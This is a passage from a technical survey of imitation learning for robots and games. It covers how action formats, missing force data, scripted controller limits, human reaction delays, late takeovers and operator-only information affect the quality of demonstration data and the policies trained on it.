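Feng and colleagues found that counting from the start of the chunk beat counting from the previous step by more than 10% on average, and they give a mathematical reason. Let the policy's increments for steps $1$ to $k$ contain errors $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_k$. If each increment starts from the previous predicted position, the position error at step $j$ is the sum of all the errors so far:

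$$e_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \epsilon_i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e = L_k\,\epsilon$$

where $L_k$ is a $k \times k$ matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above. The worst-case amplification is the largest possible ratio of $\|e\|$ to $\|\epsilon\|$, the lengths of the two error vectors. This is the largest singular value of $L_k$.

It is easier to find by running the sum backwards. The inverse matrix $D_k$ takes differences, $\epsilon_j = e_j - e_{j-1}$, and the largest singular value of $L_k$ is one over the smallest singular value of $D_k$. The product $D_k D_k^\top$ has $-1$ beside the diagonal and $2$ on it, except for a $1$ in the first corner. The eigenvalues of this matrix have a standard formula, and their square roots are the singular values of $D_k$:

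$$\sigma_i(D_k) = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{(2i-1)\pi}{2(2k+1)}\right), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, k$$

The smallest is at $i = 1$. Since $\sin x \approx x$ for small $x$,

$$\|L_k\|_2 = \frac{1}{2\sin\!\big(\pi/(4k+2)\big)} \approx \frac{2k+1}{\pi}$$

The worst-case error therefore grows roughly in proportion to chunk length. When increments are measured from the start of the chunk, each position depends on only one prediction, so $e = \epsilon$ and the factor is 1 at any length. The same holds for absolute commands, so this result cannot explain why they did worse.

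For $k = 16$ the factor is $33/\pi$, or about 10.5. If every increment is 1 mm too long, the gripper is 1 mm off after the first step, 2 mm after the second and 16 mm after the last. The input error vector has length $\sqrt{16} = 4$ mm and the output error vector has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + 16^2} \approx 38.7$ mm. This is an amplification of 9.7, so a constant error comes close to the worst case. If each command is instead measured from the gripper's position at the start of the chunk, the same 1 mm error leaves the gripper 1 mm off at every step.

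Errors that vary in sign accumulate less. Independent random errors of typical size 1 mm leave the gripper about 4 mm off after 16 steps, and errors that alternate between +1 mm and −1 mm never put it more than 1 mm off.

The comparison also assumes that the policy makes errors of the same size in both formats, which is debatable because offsets from the start of the chunk get larger as the chunk goes on, and larger numbers are usually harder to predict precisely. For example, if a gripper moves 5 mm per step and the policy always predicts 1% too little, the gripper ends up 0.8 mm short after 16 steps whether the policy predicts 16 increments or a single 80 mm offset. Experiments are needed to measure how often step-by-step increments fail in the way the proof describes. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, with chunks of 24 steps, the two kinds of relative command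 came within 2.5 points of each other for every policy. Its step-by-step version measured each increment from the pose the arm had actually reached, whereas Feng and colleagues added increments to predicted poses, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### A robot that needed absolute commands

A November 2026 result goes against the general preference for relative commands. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot with two arms, a movable torso and a wheeled base. The demonstrators wore a headset and sensor-equipped grippers and did the tasks themselves, with no robot present. Software then computed whole-body postures that followed the recorded head and hand movements without hitting the surroundings.

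The policy trained on absolute joint commands averaged 77.7% task progress over three tasks, compared with 27.5% for relative joint commands and 25.1% for end-effector commands. One task was to lift a tennis-ball canister out of a deep box, which requires raising the elbow over the rim. End-effector commands specify where the gripper should go and leave the elbow to a controller, and the policy trained on them made no progress on this task. Relative joint commands included the elbow's motion, but the robot drifted. When opening a refrigerator, it often missed the small notch in the door where it had to put the gripper.

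Measuring relative commands from the start of a chunk stops errors from adding up within the chunk, but the next chunk still begins wherever the robot has ended up, whereas an absolute command pulls the robot back to the intended position. This correction probably matters more for a robot with 20 joint and gripper positions to control than for a six-joint arm bolted to a table, and Feng and colleagues left open whether their findings would apply to more complex robots. Relative commands measured from the start of the chunk look like a sensible default for fixed arms with cameras, but a poor choice for other robots without testing.

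### Recordings that leave out the force

All of these formats describe where the robot goes, but not how hard it presses. Two demonstrations of a pushing task can follow the same path with different amounts of force, which is why replaying the recorded positions failed to pump the hand sanitizer in Li and colleagues' experiment.

In *Beyond Implicit Force*, Wong, Liu and Dayoub (2026) isolated this effect on a robot that an operator controls by moving a second arm, the leader. The robot's own arm, the follower, copies the leader's joint angles. When the follower meets resistance, it stops short while the leader keeps moving, so the gap between their positions reflects the force. Policies for this kind of robot usually learn to predict the leader's positions. Wong and colleagues trained one policy to predict those and another to predict the positions the follower reached, which removes the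 gap from the second policy's training targets.

| Training target | Motor current as input | Wiping a board | Inserting a plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader positions | no | 60% | 30% |
| Follower positions | no | 15% | 0% |
| Leader positions | yes | 90% | 70% |
| Follower positions | yes | 95% | 50% |

The policy that learned follower positions tended to hover above the board instead of pressing on it. Giving it the motor current, a rough measure of torque, more than made up for the loss. The samples are small (20 trials per policy for wiping and 10 for the plug), but a fall from 60% to 15% is unlikely to be due to chance.

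Motor current also helped the policies that already had leader positions, so the gap between the arms carries only part of the information. In another task, the robot pressed a bottle that was either soft or stiff and had to back off if it was stiff. The two versions looked alike, and neither policy without motor current handled the stiff one correctly in any of ten trials. With motor current, the policies succeeded in eight and seven trials.

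*DexForce* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes force in the action itself. A demonstrator guided one or two fingers of a robot hand through six tasks that depend on contact, such as unscrewing a nut and flipping a box. Each fingertip had a force sensor at its base, and the demonstrator held the finger above the sensor so that their grip did not disturb the readings.

The hand's controller behaves like a spring, as the arm's did in the sanitizer task. When a finger is still, the force it applies is

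$$F = K_p\,(x_d - x_c)$$

where $x_d$ is the commanded position, $x_c$ the actual one and $K_p$ the stiffness. To press with the measured force $f$, the finger needs a target beyond the recorded position $x_o$. Chen and colleagues compute this force-informed target as

$$x_f = x_o + K_f\, f$$

For an ideal spring, $K_f$ would be the inverse of $K_p$, but they tuned $K_f$ by hand until the robot could replay the demonstrations successfully, and settled on 1/220. With positions in metres and forces in newtons, a 2-newton press moves the target about 9 mm past the surface. The robot then replayed each demonstration with these targets to record the camera images.

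Policies trained on force-informed targets succeeded in 76% of trials on average, ranging from 57% for opening an AirPods case to 90% for sliding a cube. Policies trained on the recorded positions almost never succeeded. Their fingers usually reached the object but then failed to press on it. On the nut task, the position-only policy unscrewed the nut in 23 of 30 trials by pushing its corners around, but it never gripped the nut to lift it off.

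Both sets of policies received the force readings as input, but unlike in Wong and colleagues' experiment, this was not enough to make a policy that had learned positions work. The controllers may explain the difference, because a stiff motor controller turns a small position error into much more force than a soft spring does.

### A scripted demonstrator's speed limits

The demonstrator can also be a program, whose control settings then affect the recorded actions. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) used a script to generate demonstrations in simulation. The script picked a grasp and moved the gripper through a list of waypoints, using a controller that commanded more speed the further away the next waypoint was. Such a controller soon saturates at its maximum command, so the recorded action is the same whether the gripper is 10 cm or 30 cm from the next waypoint.

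They trained the same pretrained model, $\pi_{0.5}$, on 50 successful scripted demonstrations per task and on 50 human ones. Then they lowered the script's speed and rotation limits to human levels, generated the demonstrations again and repeated the training. These are the results for one set of ten tasks:

| Measure | Script | Script with human limits | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated frames | 15.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
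| Jerk | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Prediction error before training | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Task success after training | 55.3% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

Saturation and jerk describe the data. On the vertical axis alone, the original script saturated in about half of all frames, compared with 9% for people. The prediction error measures how well $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts the recorded actions before training on any of them. Only the last row measures whether the robot does the task.

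Changing the limits removed the difference in model fit but closed only 4.9 points of the 42.5-point gap in success. That gain is uncertain, because success with the original script varied by about five points between training runs. The script-trained policy later practised the tasks through reinforcement learning, with a reward for success. This raised its success to 96.2%, although it still saturated its commands almost as often as the script had. Saturation is therefore a poor explanation for most of the gap. Kingetsu and colleagues suggest that the shape of the paths or the choice of grasps may matter more, but they did not test either.

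A policy can succeed more often even as its fit gets worse. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, one change to how a policy sampled its actions raised both its average position error, from 18.4 to 24.4 mm, and its success rate, from 42.8% to 48.3%.

### What software can still change afterwards

For some of these choices, engineers can try all the options by converting an existing dataset, but other choices determine what the dataset contains.

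| The file contains | Wanted later | Can software compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Gripper pose | Yes, though a miscalibrated joint makes it wrong |
| Gripper pose | Joint angles | Only partly if several postures reach the same pose |
| Absolute positions | Relative positions | Yes, by subtraction |
| Increments | Absolute positions | Yes, if the file includes the starting pose |
| Positions and forces | Commands that reproduce the force | Approximately, given the controller's stiffness |
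| Positions only | Commands that reproduce the force | No |
| Saturated commands | What the controller would have asked for | Not from the commands alone |

Commands and measured movements differ even when nothing is in the way. *SPACE* (2026) points out that a controller that tracks imperfectly produces less motion than commanded. If an arm covers 80% of each commanded step, a 10 mm command moves it 8 mm. Someone who saves only the measured movement and replays it as a command gets 6.4 mm.

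In free space, software can correct for much of this. Liu and colleagues used separate recordings of their robot to estimate how many time steps each joint took to reach its target. They then labelled each moment of a demonstration with the position that the joint would reach that many steps later:

$$a_{t,i} = \hat q_{t+k_i,\,i}$$

Here $\hat q$ is the computed position of joint $i$, and $k_i$ is that joint's delay. Defining the action this way raised average task progress by 24 points compared with using the next position, without any new demonstrations.

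It doesn't work when the robot is in contact with an object, because setting the target deeper adds force but no movement. On two tasks with a lot of contact, folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket, the policy trained on human recordings averaged 6.8% progress. Liu and colleagues had to go back to the robot and have an operator correct the policy as it ran. After two rounds, each with 60 successful corrected runs per task, progress reached 79.8%.

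## Reaction time and Atari games that pause for the player

Liu and colleagues corrected the delay between a command and the robot's movement. The person's reaction time adds a delay before the command, so in a fast task the recording can pair an action with a later picture than the one the person reacted to.

Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, recorded people playing 20 Atari games through an interface designed to allow for players' reaction time. The game stops at every frame until the player presses a key. If the player holds a key down, the game runs at 20 frames per second instead of the usual 60. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, had tried a similar set-up with three players and eight games, on the grounds that people take about 250 ms on average to respond to something on the screen.

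### What a late key press teaches

In the game Breakout, the player slides a paddle sideways to stop a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the ball is heading for a spot to the left of the paddle, so the correct move is left. At normal speed the player presses the key 287 ms later. By then 17 frames have passed and the ball is gone. If the player pressed nothing in between, behaviour cloning gets these examples:

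| Frame | On the screen | Recorded action | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ball falling to the left of the paddle | None | Stay still when the ball is falling to the left |
| 8 | Ball lower | None | Stay still as the ball gets closer |
| 17 | Ball past the paddle | Left | Move left once the ball is lost |
| 0, with the game paused | Ball falling to the left of the paddle | Left | Move left when the ball is falling to the left |

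This delay does more harm when actions are short. Suppose a player presses and releases every button 17 frames late. If the player should hold "left" for 60 frames, the first 17 are missing the "left" label, the next 43 are labeled correctly, and the 17 frames after the hold should have ended are wrongly labeled "left". If the player should tap "left" for only ten frames, every "left" label is on the wrong frame.

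### The recordings and the players' scores

Four amateurs who knew the games recorded 117 hours of play in 15-minute sessions. The recordings contain 7.9 million actions and 329 million gaze samples from an eye tracker.

Those totals give an average of about 18.8 frames per second. Since the maximum with a key held down was 20, the players must have held a key most of the time and stopped the game only occasionally. Atari-HEAD is therefore mostly slow play with the option of stopping. At 20 frames per second, a player who takes 250 ms to release a key is five frames late, compared with 15 at full speed. Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method matches state and action at every time step is therefore too strong for those stretches of play.

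Zhang and colleagues compare their players' scores with those in earlier work, including a real-time dataset by Hester and colleagues. Here are five of the games:

| Game | Real time, best | Paused, best in 15 minutes | Paused, up to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 79 | 554 | 864 |
| Asterix | 18,100 | 135,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 46,000 | 270,400 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 55,021 | 36,061 | 93,721 |
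| Enduro | 803 | 392 | 4,886 |

Hester and colleagues report best real-time human scores for 14 of the 20 games, and the best 15-minute session of paused play beat those scores in only seven. But 15 minutes of paused play covers less than five minutes of normal play, which limits the score in a game like Enduro, where points build up over time. In the longer sessions, with one player per game, paused play beat the best real-time scores in all 14 games.

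Part of the improvement probably comes from players having time to look around. In one real-time game of Freeway, a player was looking at a red car, and 205 ms later a pink car hit their chicken. In paused play, the time players took varied widely. A simple position in Frostbite took one glance and 217 ms, while a complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 ms.

### Whether the policies were better

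Zhang and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning network on their paused-play data and compared its scores with those that Hester and colleagues and Kurin and colleagues had published for networks trained on real-time data. On Montezuma's Revenge, the network trained on paused play scored 970 points, compared with 576 for Hester and colleagues and 36 for Kurin and colleagues. On Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 1,168, compared with 692 and 418. The human scores show that the paused demonstrations were better, but the policy scores cannot isolate the effect of pausing because the learners, players and amounts of data all differed.

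In Breakout, however, the game Zhang and colleagues use to explain the problem, the policy trained on paused play did worse. It scored 1.3, compared with 3.5 for the one trained on Hester and colleagues' data, even though the paused players averaged 440. Correct labels weren't enough to produce a good policy. The policy predicted the players' actions 80.7% of the time, but always guessing the most common action would have achieved 80.0%, so it had learned very little about the moments when a different action was needed.

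Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the gaze data to predict where a player would look, then highlighted those parts of the picture for the policy. Scores rose in 19 of the 20 games, by 115% on average. Much of that average comes from Breakout, where the score rose from 1.3 to 16.1. The median gain was about 52%.

### Shifting the labels instead

Pausing requires control over the game. A simpler remedy is to record at full speed and then shift every action earlier by an estimated reaction time of $\delta$ frames, so that frame $i$ is paired with the action from frame $i+\delta$. People who record computer use face a similar choice when they decide which screenshot to store with a click.

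Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tested this by training the same learner on real-time play from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, which Kurin and colleagues collected online, and on paused play from Atari-HEAD. For three of the five real-time games, a shift of five frames, or 83 ms, gave the largest gain. Moderate shifts made little difference in Ms. Pac-Man. Video Pinball scores were highest with no shift, though the policy still played worse than random key presses. With the paused data, a shift of two frames brought small but consistent gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Space Invaders. Two frames are 33 ms of game time but 100 ms for a player running the game at 20 frames per second, which fits the idea that people still reacted late while holding a key.

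The two datasets have three games in common, and paused play gave the best policy in only one of them, Space Invaders. For Montezuma's Revenge, the best policy came from the top 5% of games played in real time, shifted by five frames, and scored 1,812, well above the 970 that Zhang and colleagues got from paused play. The best policy for Ms. Pac-Man also used shifted real-time data, though the differences there were small. The players and the amounts of data still differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pausing either. But it suggests that shifted data from good real-time players can work as well as data from paused play, at least in some games.

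Kanervisto and colleagues recommend a shift of 100 ms for human data, much less than the 250 to 300 ms that Zhang and colleagues give for human reaction time. One likely reason is that players often plan a move before the event that calls for it, so the recorded action is on time or even early.

A single shift has to cover all these cases. If the reaction time $d$ varies from one decision to the next, the average squared timing error after a shift of $\delta$ is

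$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d-\delta)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(d) + \big(\mathbb{E}[d]-\delta\big)^2$$

The best choice of $\delta$ removes only the second term. If the game had kept running at 60 frames per second during the two Frostbite decisions, the best compromise would be a shift of about 690 ms, or 41 frames. The quick action would then land 28 frames too early and the slow one 28 frames too late. A shift also cannot improve the decision. A player in a running game could rarely spend 1,158 ms thinking, so they would have chosen a hastier action, and moving its label back does not turn it into the action they would have chosen with more time.

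These policies received only the current picture. If a policy also receives earlier pictures, a late action can be matched to the event that prompted it, so the example is no longer wrong. The policy will still learn to react as late as the person did. *Faynt* (2026) trained Transformers, networks that process sequences, on about 840,000 human replays of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, with no added delay. Before any reinforcement learning, the better of two versions scored 69.7% in 152 games against earlier agents. Real-time recordings can evidently train a strong player, but some opponents had a built-in delay of 21 or 24 frames, so part of the advantage may come from quicker reactions.

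### When the game stops waiting

A policy trained on paused play may later have to act in a game that keeps running. It takes time to compute each action, and its training data contain no examples of recovering from a late action, because the game paused for the players.

Whether a game pauses while a language model responds can greatly affect how well the model plays. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game, with and without a pause during each response. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, beat a faster model called Jev in five of the six when the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In *Orak* (2025), every language model tested scored zero at StarCraft's hard level when the game ran in real time. Both experiments show that slow decisions can hurt performance,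 but neither involved learning from demonstrations, so they don't show what the training data should look like.

In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a policy cloned from a script that plays a shooting scene in the game Doom. The script needs practically no time to react, much like a player whose game waits. The policy was also quick, with a median decision time of about 2 ms in a game that advances every 28.6 ms. An evaluation that rounded decision times to whole game steps predicted almost no loss from running live, but the share of shots that hit fell by 14.8 percentage points when the policy ran live.

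To find out how much of the policy's shortfall came from lateness, they added a version of the script that waits for the policy's answer before each move, throws the answer away and plays its own move. If $a$ is the hit rate, the gap between script and policy splits into two parts:

$$a_{\text{script}} - a_{\text{policy}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{script}} - a_{\text{waiting script}})}_{\text{late decisions}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{waiting script}} - a_{\text{policy}})}_{\text{worse decisions}}$$

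On one computer, late decisions lowered the hit rate by 6.5 to 8.7 points, and worse decisions lowered it by 6.3 to 8.6. On another computer, which almost never skipped a game step, late decisions had no such effect, but worse decisions still lowered the hit rate by 5.6 points. Two rounds of DAgger in the running game raised the hit rate by 2.6 points on one computer and 3.1 on the other. This suggests collecting some corrections at full speed before relying on a policy trained from paused demonstrations at that speed, although a script gives more consistent corrections than a person does.

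Another remedy is to have the policy predict the game's state at the time its action will take effect. In *At Human Speed* (2018), agents trained by reinforcement learning got drastically worse at Melee and several Atari games as the delay before their actions grew. Agents with a learned model that predicted the game's next states could challenge world-class Melee players despite a human-like delay.

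### Robots and falling balls

Experimenters cannot pause a physical task such as ping-pong while the operator thinks, but engineers can reduce the delay that the machine adds. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a teleoperation system for a humanoid robot with a delay of about 54 ms between the operator's movement and the robot's. Ten earlier systems, timed from their published videos, had delays ranging from about 180 ms to more than 700 ms.

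Much of the difference comes from the motor controller. If it receives only a target position, its damping resists all movement, including the movement the operator wants, so the joint trails behind a moving target. The remedy is to send the target's speed as well, scaled by a factor $\eta$ between 0 and 1. For slow movements the lag is then roughly

$$\ell \approx \frac{2(1-\eta)}{\omega_n}$$

where $\omega_n$ measures how stiff and quick the controller is. At 10 radians per second, the lag falls from 200 ms with $\eta = 0$ to 20 ms with $\eta = 0.9$. The real saving was about 70 ms, partly because the software that steers the robot had already learned to compensate for some of the lag.

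The developers then added the delay back artificially and repeated three tasks, with ten trials at each setting:

| Total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

The fall from eight returns in ten to two is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in stacking time is less certain, because individual times varied by several seconds. These results are for operators, and nobody trained a policy on the delayed demonstrations. However, a dataset collected with a 200 ms delay would contain few successful returns, and its action labels would lag further behind the events that prompted them. If the file records the robot's own movement as the action, at 20 steps per second, and the operator takes 200 ms to react,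 a correction appears five steps after its cause with the fast system and eight with the slow one.

In *Deep Imitation Learning for Humanoid Loco-manipulation through Human Teleoperation*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2023) had earlier added 250 and 500 ms of delay to a simulated humanoid controlled through a VR headset. Operators unlocked a door latch and moved a hammer, 25 times each per setting. They rated their workload higher and performed worse as the delay increased. Seo and colleagues conclude that delay also makes the demonstrations worse. They trained policies that succeeded in 92% of trials on the latch and 68% on the hammer, but did not compare policies trained on data collected with different delays.

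On Seo and colleagues' real robot, the control delay averaged 122 ms with a standard deviation of 190 ms. A fixed shift would help little, since the standard deviation is larger than the average. They advise collecting data and running the policy on the same set-up, so that the policy at least encounters delays like those in its training data.

### Corrections that come too late

People are also slow to take over when a policy they are supervising goes wrong. Part of this delay is reaction time, and the rest comes from distraction or from waiting to see whether the policy recovers. If a car drifts off the road and the supervisor grabs the wheel just before it hits a tree, the recorded correction shows how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road.

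*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an existing method that treats a fixed stretch of driving before each takeover as bad. The bad states begin shortly before the person takes over and end shortly before they hand back control. This method has the same weakness as a fixed label shift. A short window misses the original mistake if the person reacted slowly, and a long one labels a lot of good driving as bad if they reacted quickly.

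Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ask the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was on four levels: a minor mistake, a serious one that would soon cause a crash, a critical situation, and a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. The supervisor can do this afterwards, without estimating a time in milliseconds.

The method assumes that a person takes over when the mistakes in a recent stretch of driving add up to more than they will tolerate, and that the level they report reflects that tolerance. If someone took over at level 2, the stretch before it must be worse than any stretch that the same person let pass at level 1 or 2. A stretch that they let pass at level 3 might be worse still, so the method does not compare those two. From many such pairs, a network learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action in each state.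 The model for the probability that stretch $i$ is worse than stretch $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}, \qquad C_i = \sum_{(s,a)\in i} c(s,a)$$

If the total costs are 2.5 and 1, for example, the probability is 0.82. The comparisons rank only whole stretches, so Zhu and colleagues also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. They then train the policy to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else. The policy can therefore learn from the seconds before a takeover, even though the file contains no correct action for them.

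With human supervisors in a simulated highway, the policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for ordinary learning from the same takeovers and 100% for the fixed-window method. Part of that advantage came from additional unsupervised runs, whose crashes the software labelled automatically. Without them, the rate was 50%. Honest reports of lateness also matter, because the rate rose from 34% to 58% when the labels were the levels of lateness supervisors had been asked to aim for instead of the levels they reported. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, the policy completed 72% of runs, compared with 61% for ordinary learning. At an intersection, it completed about as many runs as ordinary learning, with slightly fewer crashes.

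None of these driving tests varied the delay. To vary it, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid with a program as the expert, and trained the same ordinary method on three datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, and the rate of runs that ended early tripled. This is direct evidence that late corrections make a worse policy, although the program was late because it tolerated more error, not because it had a reaction time. On the long-delay data, the new method reached 3,863, recovering a little over 60% of the lost reward. Training on the noise-based costs alone reached 3,587, so the information about lateness accounts for only part of the recovery.

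## What the operator sees and what the policy is given

An operator can act at the right moment and still record a misleading example if they know something the cameras did not capture. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, tested this on a two-armed robot that had to pick up a block with whichever arm was nearer and place it. The block started outside the robot's field of view.

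The team collected demonstrations in three ways. An operator standing in the room could see the block and reached for it directly. An operator watching through the robot's view also reached directly, because they already knew where the block was. In the searching version, the operator made the robot lean over and find the block before choosing an arm. The team fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on each kind of data and tested each resulting policy in 30 trials.

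| Demonstrations | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in the room | 50% | 33% |
| Robot's view, position already known | 53% | 40% |
| Robot's view, with a search | 100% | 60% |

Guessing would pick the correct arm half the time. The search raised the rate of correct picks by 47 percentage points over the other robot-view demonstrations (95% confidence interval 27 to 64). The rise in final success from 40% to 60% is less certain because it is a difference between 12 and 18 successes out of 30.

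Assuming that reaching with the wrong arm always led to failure, the three policies succeeded in 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 trials in which they chose the correct arm. The search therefore seems to have corrected the choice of arm without making the policy better at grasping. The experiment covers one task and one pretrained model, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

### Why more demonstrations do not help

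Let $z$ be the side the block is on. The operator knows $z$ and picks an arm accordingly, but the saved observation $o_R$ does not contain it. The recorded actions then follow a mixture:

$$p(a \mid o_R) = \sum_z p(z \mid o_R)\,\pi_H(a \mid o_R, z)$$

If the block is on each side equally often and the first picture looks the same either way, half the recordings with that picture show the left arm moving and half show the right.

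Suppose operators reach 30 cm to the left or right, depending on where the block is, but the policy's observation $o_R$ does not show the block's side $z$. If both sides are equally likely, a policy trained with squared error learns the average action, $\bar a(o_R) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid o_R]$, which is a reach straight ahead. A diffusion or flow-matching policy instead samples one of the two reaches and picks the correct one with probability $\sum_z p(z \mid o_R)^2$, or 50%. If the block were on the left 80% of the time, sampling would be correct 68% of the time, while always reaching left would be correct 80% of the time.

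The squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\pi(o_R)-a|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\hat\pi(o_R)-\bar a(o_R)|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,|a-\bar a(o_R)|^2$$

More demonstrations can reduce the first part, the policy's error in estimating the average, but the second part stays at 900 cm² in this example. A policy can estimate the share of leftward reaches to within about 5 percentage points from 100 demonstrations and about half a point from 10,000, but the share is still one half. The same reasoning applies when a person writing an example answer knows a fact that the language model lacks.

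It also explains why matching the viewpoints was not enough. The operator who already knew the block's position saw the same picture as the robot but still relied on their memory of $z$. An operator who has to search makes the same leaning movement whichever side the block is on, so a policy can learn to lean without knowing $z$. The next picture shows the block, which leaves only one term of the mixture. If the robot looks away again before reaching, the policy will also need the earlier picture.

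### Showing the operator less

Matching the operator's view to the policy's can work well when the operator has no other source of information. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), operators drove mobile robots using only the live stream from the onboard camera. Every policy trained on their data substantially outperformed its counterpart trained on data from operators who could see the whole scene, even though the camera-only operators may have chosen worse routes.

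The camera can also follow the operator's attention. *Vision in Action* (2025) describes a robot whose movable head camera gave the operator their only view of the task. Policies given that camera's images performed 45% better on average than policies given images from a fixed chest camera and wrist cameras. When the robot reached for a cup inside a shelf, the shelf blocked the right wrist camera's view, and the chest camera could not see the cup.

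In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) went further and hid part of the scene from the operator that the policy would later see. Operators used a SpaceMouse to insert differently shaped pegs into matching holes while watching through cameras on the robot's wrist. For some demonstrations, software masked the hole in the live video, so the operator had to try different positions and angles until the peg went in. The saved images still showed the hole, and the robot also recorded forces.

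Zisselman and colleagues trained the policies on square and star-shaped pegs, with 400 demonstrations for each kind of view. They then tested the policies on those shapes and two new ones, with 24 attempts per shape. They also tried adding random noise to the operator's video instead of a mask.

| Operator's view | Operator's success | Square, star | Plus, ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% |
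| Moderate noise | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |

An operator who can see a star-shaped hole turns the peg to fit it, but that movement is of little use for an elliptical hole. Feeling for the right angle works for both shapes. The policy needs memory to imitate this, because each attempt depends on what has already failed. Zisselman and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

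Demonstrations with a mask were longer, so the policy may simply have benefited from more data. Zisselman and colleagues checked this in a maze game where the operator saw either the whole maze or only the area around their character. Players with the restricted view took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for players with the full view. To match the total number of steps, they trained the full-view policy on more than twice as many games, but it was still weak on new mazes.

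Their theoretical bound on the loss from moving to new tasks contains a term proportional to

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks and $I$ measures how much the operator's decisions draw on information about the particular task. In this term, halving $I$ is worth as much as doubling the number of tasks. Another term grows if the restricted operator chooses worse actions, which fits the poor results with very strong noise. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, so it applies to the maze but not directly to the robot arm.

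### Three drawings of a robot hand

An interface can also draw the same scene in different ways. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* describes PointHand, an interface built by Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues for controlling a five-fingered robot hand. Operators tried to put a mug in a box by moving their own hand in front of a tracking device while watching a simulated robot on a flat screen.

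Eighteen novices each saw one of three drawings of the robot hand, with six novices per drawing. The first showed the hand's real shape, the second showed 11 coloured points at the fingertips and joints, and the third showed the same points with only the five on the thumb and index finger coloured and the rest grey. The points let the operator see what the hand would otherwise hide. Four experts used the real shape. Each person made 100 attempts, for 2,200 in total.

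The drawing affected only the operator's screen. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave one policy the robot's joint and wrist readings and a point cloud of the scene (a set of positions measured by a depth camera), which always showed the real hand. Another policy received the 11 hand points and two points on the mug. They trained both policies on the same sample of 100 successful demonstrations per drawing, and repeated this with five different samples. The last two columns show how often the policies placed the mug within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

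| Operators and drawing | Successful demonstrations | Point-cloud policy | Keypoint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real shape | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all points coloured | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index coloured | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real shape | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Colouring only the thumb and index finger gave novices the most successes and the lowest workload ratings. But success rates varied widely within each group of six, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on these differences. Among the novice demonstration sets, the one collected with this colouring produced the worst point-cloud policy and the best keypoint policy.

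This may be because these operators relied on the positions of the thumb and index finger, which the keypoint policy receives directly. A point-cloud policy has to infer them from hundreds of unlabelled points. The same movement may therefore look consistent in one representation and inconsistent in the other.

The results at 400 steps support this explanation only modestly. The change from last to first rests on margins of 1.4 and 1.0 points, and data from novices who saw the real hand gained almost as much from the keypoint policy (8.7 points against 11.0). Novices who saw all the points in colour also shared the policy's representation, but their data gained nothing. The evidence is stronger at 200 steps, where switching to keypoints added 15.0 points for the thumb-and-index data and only 1.0 for the real-shape data. Sharing a representation may help a policy act sooner if the operator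 can use that representation easily.

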